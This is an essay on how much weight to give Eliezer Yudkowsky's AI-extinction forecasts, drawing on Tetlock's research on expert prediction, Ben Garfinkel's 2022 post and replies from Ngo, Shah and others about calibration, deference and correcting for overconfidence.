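Fame may be a poor substitute for a record of accurate predictions, even though people should eventually stop listening to experts who are usually wrong. Over about twenty years, starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists to predict such things as inflation, elections and wars, then compared their answers with what happened. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions. Marquette University Law School puts the number at 82,000, perhaps because it counts the probability of each possible answer separately. On average, the experts did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

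The famous experts Tetlock studied did worse than the unknown ones. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes his finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who got little public attention.

Tetlock found that the experts' style of thinking mattered more than their qualifications or politics. The experts he called hedgehogs explained many things with one big idea and often said that something was certain or impossible. Those he called foxes drew on many ideas, often used "however" to qualify what they said, and were more accurate. *The Problem with Punditry* reports that the worst forecasters in Tetlock's study were the "doomsters", who gave an average probability of 70% to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time. Someone who says 70% every time and is right 12% of the time has a Brier score of 0.44, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always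 saying 50%. The optimists were not much better, giving 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time.

Yudkowsky is famous, has one big theory and is almost certain of a bleak outcome, so these results are a reason for caution, though a weak one in any individual case. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reported a correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and being less prominent. If both traits are normally distributed, about 59% of the less balanced half of experts would also be in the more prominent half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. Tetlock also thought that the cause ran both ways, since journalists like to quote confident people, who also like being quoted.

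Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet against Yudkowsky on the end of the world, argued in a 2005 Econlib post that Tetlock had asked about controversial questions and not about the core findings on which experts agree. An economist who can't predict next year's inflation may still be right about what rent control does. This is a good defence of economics, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky much, because whether AI will kill everyone is a very controversial question.

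Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be overrepresented in a list of the most far-sighted predictions of the past fifty years, although they did worse than foxes on average. Suppose a hundred hedgehogs each give a 90% chance to a different dramatic event, and each event really has a 10% chance. About ten of them will be right and look like visionaries. A fox who gave every event 10% would have a far better Brier score (0.09 against 0.73), but people wouldn't remember the fox for predicting any of them.

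This makes it hard to interpret how early Yudkowsky took AI seriously. He may have had better foresight than other people, or he may be one of the ten. Even if he is one of the ten, somebody who wanted a list of events worth preparing for would have learned more from the hedgehogs than from the fox.

### Garfinkel's argument

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk from AI more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-middle single-digit percentages, which he called extremely high. He also noted that Yudkowsky had never asked anyone to defer to him and had often warned against it.

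Garfinkel worried about the effect of Yudkowsky's April 2022 announcement that humanity was almost certain to lose. It contained few new arguments but frightened many people, and Garfinkel thought the same words from someone else would have had much less effect. He thought excessive fear could damage people's health, lead them to neglect other risks and make the whole community look like a cult.

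Garfinkel accepted two good reasons to give Yudkowsky extra weight: Yudkowsky had probably spent more time on AI risk than anyone else, and he had developed many of the original arguments. But Garfinkel also gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence, ranging from predictions about nanotechnology that Yudkowsky made when he was about twenty to Yudkowsky's later failure to acknowledge such mistakes. Garfinkel thought these examples at least cancelled out the reasons for giving him extra weight.

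After discussion in the comments, he wrote that this central claim was "importantly under-supported". He had presented evidence of overconfidence but had barely weighed it against Yudkowsky's experience and originality. He said he should either have defended the claim properly or offered the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. Commenters had also shown him a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant in the example about whether we can infer advanced AI's behaviour from theorems on rational choice, so he would have added caveats to that example or left it out.

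Garfinkel also said he had found his examples some years earlier, while reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, and he planned to write a post saying so. When he realised he couldn't show the examples were representative, he called them "cherry-picked" instead.

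Garfinkel still thought the examples suggested a bias towards dramatic predictions. One critic had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay, which anyone might have written. Garfinkel answered that very few people of high-school age conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it and spend years working there. Yudkowsky's old belief also closely resembles his current one.

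He also still thought that the inventor of an idea isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. We wouldn't assume that the first physicist to propose the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is the best person to ask about it today. Inventors know their ideas well, but they also become attached to them, and a person can be early just by believing things before there is enough evidence. Sceptics who were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds.

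Some of Yudkowsky's defenders pointed to how many people he had persuaded to work on AI safety. Garfinkel thought this had probably done a lot of good but was irrelevant to whether people should defer to him. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written all his work but published none of it, and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. In that case, Yudkowsky would have had no influence, but we would have exactly as much reason to trust his judgment.

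This seems right, and so does Garfinkel's retreat. Six examples chosen for being bad can show that someone is sometimes badly overconfident, but not whether he deserves the same weight as other researchers. That depends on how often he was right and on how the others would look if their bad examples were picked out in the same way.

### Is originality a reason to defer?

Oliver Habryka gave Yudkowsky and Hanson a great deal of credit for recognising early that AI was important. He argued that forecasting technology is extremely hard and that both men had done far better than the usual standard. Another participant thought Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to about AGI and its risks from about 2004 to 2014, and probably still among the ten best after that. This participant also thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, and advised people to move towards "we're probably doomed"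 without adopting his 99%.

Habryka's argument supports listening to Yudkowsky rather than to a typical pundit of 2008. Garfinkel, however, was comparing him with people who work on AI risk today, nearly all of whom accept that AI is important. Yudkowsky recognized this early, but that is a reason to trust him over them on the questions they still disagree about only if it came from an ability that also helps with those questions.

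Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false" and said that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. If nobody could write a post like Garfinkel's about other researchers, he thought, it was mostly because they had never made any big claims. He thought a few people produce most of the important ideas, and that hindsight makes those ideas look easier to find than they were. He would therefore defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while allowing for overconfidence. He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

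Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. He agreed with Ngo that Yudkowsky was such a thinker, but he thought the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

Ngo also warned that calibration can be a misleading guide to whom to trust. People who take everyone else's opinion into account will usually be better calibrated than people who report what their own reasoning tells them, but if everyone does this, people end up deferring to people who are deferring to each other. Goldman's analysis supports him, because an overconfident person who has thought independently may add a lot to the average opinion, while a well-calibrated person who has copied it adds nothing.

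### Can readers correct for overconfidence?

Ngo's advice was to imagine a less confident Yudkowsky and then give that version substantial weight. He illustrated this with an organisation whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's main claims. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. A funder who thinks he is overconfident by a factor of two can replace his 90% with 45%. If she gives this figure 30% of the weight, her own estimate is

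0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

That is about twice what it would have been if she had ignored him. Ngo thought that a factor of two rarely decides whether a project in such an uncertain field deserves money. Another participant disagreed, because many projects could also do harm. In nuclear policy, for example, critics can argue that any strategy makes war more likely, so a moderate change in the probabilities can turn a good plan into a bad one.

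Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the differences were much larger than a factor of two. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work that prevents extinction from a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah believed, it matters in more than half of cases, so the same work is at least 5,000 times as valuable. The 99.99% figure was second-hand, and one participant guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was closer to 95%. At 95%, pandemic work would still be at most a tenth as valuable as on Shah's view.

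Ngo then suggested that people should divide their resources among different worldviews instead of averaging probabilities. Supporters of Yudkowsky's view would get a share to spend on that view's top priorities, and they would leave decisions about pandemics to others. Ngo gave that view 15% or 20%. Shah thought this was a reasonable model but pointed out that the shares still matter, since reducing one from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all the money. The model also works better for a funder with hundreds of grants than for a student choosing a career, which she can't easily divide among several views.

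It is also hard to say how large the correction for overconfidence should be. Suppose Yudkowsky gives extinction a 99% chance. Halving this, as in Ngo's example, gives about 50%. Another common method is to halve the logarithm of the odds, which turns 99 to 1 into about 10 to 1, or 91%. We could also divide his odds by 17, because the odds stated by Tetlock's doomsters were about 17 times too high, and get 85%. These corrections put humanity's chance of survival at about 50%, 9% and 15%, and we can't tell from Yudkowsky's published remarks which one is right.

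A few hundred scored forecasts would be enough to measure how much to adjust someone's probabilities. If events she called 90% likely had happened 70% of the time, we would read her next 90% as roughly 70%, at least for similar questions. She could be badly overconfident and still very useful. A scored record therefore helps an original but overconfident thinker, since it lets other people use her opinions without guessing how much to discount them.

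### "Hero Licensing"

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book about when it is reasonable to think you know better than the experts, Yudkowsky argued against demanding proof of past success. He wrote that institutions often fail because nobody in them has both the knowledge and the incentive to do better, so an outsider can sometimes see a mistake that professionals keep making. One of his examples was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he had thought far too tight. He had reached this view by deciding which economists to believe, and he thought later events had supported it.

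The book ends with a dialogue called "Hero Licensing", set in 2010, when Yudkowsky was writing a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that later became extremely popular. A character named Pat Modesto is appalled that he thinks it might become one of the most popular works of its kind. Pat asks what Yudkowsky has done to justify this ambition, and points out that many other writers must have had the same hope. Yudkowsky complains that Pat is judging his status rather than estimating a probability. Pat feels that people need a kind of licence before they may attempt something important, and that anyone who tries without one is claiming a status he hasn't earned.

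Yudkowsky is right that people sometimes ask for credentials because they resent ambition. Everyone who has succeeded began with no successes to point to, so a rule against trying without them would prevent anyone from starting. He also had evidence that Pat lacked, since he knew what he planned to write and had some idea of how readers responded to his work.

But the dialogue is about what Yudkowsky was entitled to believe and attempt. Whether other people should have believed him is a separate question, because they didn't have his private evidence. Pat could reasonably have doubted that the story would succeed and still wished him luck. Readers could also test the claim quickly and easily by reading a few chapters, but they can't test a prediction about the end of the world that way.

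A forecasting record also differs from the licences Yudkowsky objects to. Universities and professional bodies decide who gets a credential, and they may well turn away someone with no degree and strange opinions, whereas Metaculus scores everyone by the same rule. Equal treatment should appeal to an outsider who knows better than the experts. *Inadequate Equilibria* itself recommends betting as a way to test one's judgment.

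### Do critics apply equal standards?

Rob Bensinger complained that Jotto999 accepted informal evidence against Yudkowsky but not in his favour. Anyone who judges Yudkowsky could do the same. If a critic dismisses his correct predictions because he never gave a probability, but counts an essay he wrote at twenty as a mistake, his record can only count against him.

Either standard is acceptable if critics apply it consistently. The strict one excludes Yudkowsky's old mistakes and most of his successes, leaving very little besides the Olympiad bet. But as David Manheim pointed out, hardly anyone else in the field has a scored record either, so we can't rank most researchers by the strict standard, and it gives us no reason to place Yudkowsky below his colleagues. This is close to Garfinkel's original advice to treat him like any other thoughtful researcher.

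The loose standard counts everything, including Yudkowsky's early concern about AI, his criticism of Cotra's assumptions, his expectation that a small team in a basement would build advanced AI, and his guess about nanotechnology. We would then have to apply the same standard to other researchers. Garfinkel acknowledged that it might be possible to compile an equally embarrassing list for any public intellectual. Somebody who has published millions of words over 25 years will have made more mistakes than the author of three cautious papers, so we would need to compare error rates rather than total errors.

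Garfinkel defended his one-sided list by arguing that many readers already had a very high opinion of Yudkowsky, who often mentioned his own successes. Such a list can correct the view of readers who already know about the successes, but it can mislead those who don't. In the example of the commentator who drops vague hints, ten hits favoured skill over guessing by about 29 to 1. If a listener who knows about those hits then hears about six misses, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1, which is a sensible level of doubt. A newcomer who hears about only the six misses will conclude that the evidence favours guessing by about 21 to 1.

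Zack M. Davis raised a further concern about how a confident manner affects followers. Confidence can persuade people without giving them a reason, and their agreement may then look like independent confirmation. A newcomer who meets twenty frightened people at a conference may count them as twenty pieces of evidence, when all of them became frightened after reading the same post. Yudkowsky's manner therefore makes the agreement around him less informative, even if his beliefs are correct. Equally confident critics can have the same effect on their own followers.

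### Problems, arguments and probabilities

Much of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Ngo comes from using "deference" to mean several things. A reader might defer to Yudkowsky on which problems deserve attention, which arguments are sound, or how likely a catastrophe is, and his reputation justifies a different degree of deference in each case.

Deferring to a thinker who has no scored record is most useful for choosing which problems to investigate. If he once found an important problem that almost everybody had overlooked, a reader can reasonably spend a weekend on the next one he proposes. She loses little if he is wrong, and she can stop deferring once she has looked into it herself. Calibration matters very little for this purpose, because someone who always claims to be certain but whose warnings are right one time in ten could still be an excellent guide to what is worth investigating.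 For AI risk, this kind of trust is mostly no longer needed, since many other researchers have now examined the problem and consider it serious.

A reader should defer to a thinker's arguments only where she can't check them herself. Yudkowsky has shown that he can find weak points in other people's reasoning, as he did when he suspected an adjustable number in Cotra's report. His objections are therefore likely to be worth answering, but this skill doesn't show that his own premises are true, because people who are good at finding faults in other theories often miss them in their own. A reader who can't follow the technical details would do better to look for critics who understand his arguments and have answered them point by point. Ngo, for this reason, recommended Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky instead of Garfinkel's post, and Garfinkel agreed that the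 list was more useful.

A reputation without a scored record is weakest as a reason to adopt someone's probability. Suppose a reader consults ten people who have thought carefully about AI. Nine give extinction a 10% chance, and Yudkowsky gives it 99%. If she weights them equally, the average is about 19%. If she gives Yudkowsky double weight for his experience and originality, it is about 26%. To reach 50%, she would have to give him about 45% of the total weight, and nothing he has published would justify that much.

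Even the 19% depends on whom she consults. People who think AI is harmless rarely spend years studying its dangers, so Garfinkel suspected that the average among those who do may be too high. Some of the nine may also have taken part of their concern from Yudkowsky, and if so, she is already counting him more than once. A good scored record would help less here than she might hope, because the tournament's organisers found that accuracy on short-range questions was almost no guide to whose estimates of risk by 2100 to trust. It would at least show her how often the things Yudkowsky calls nearly certain happen.
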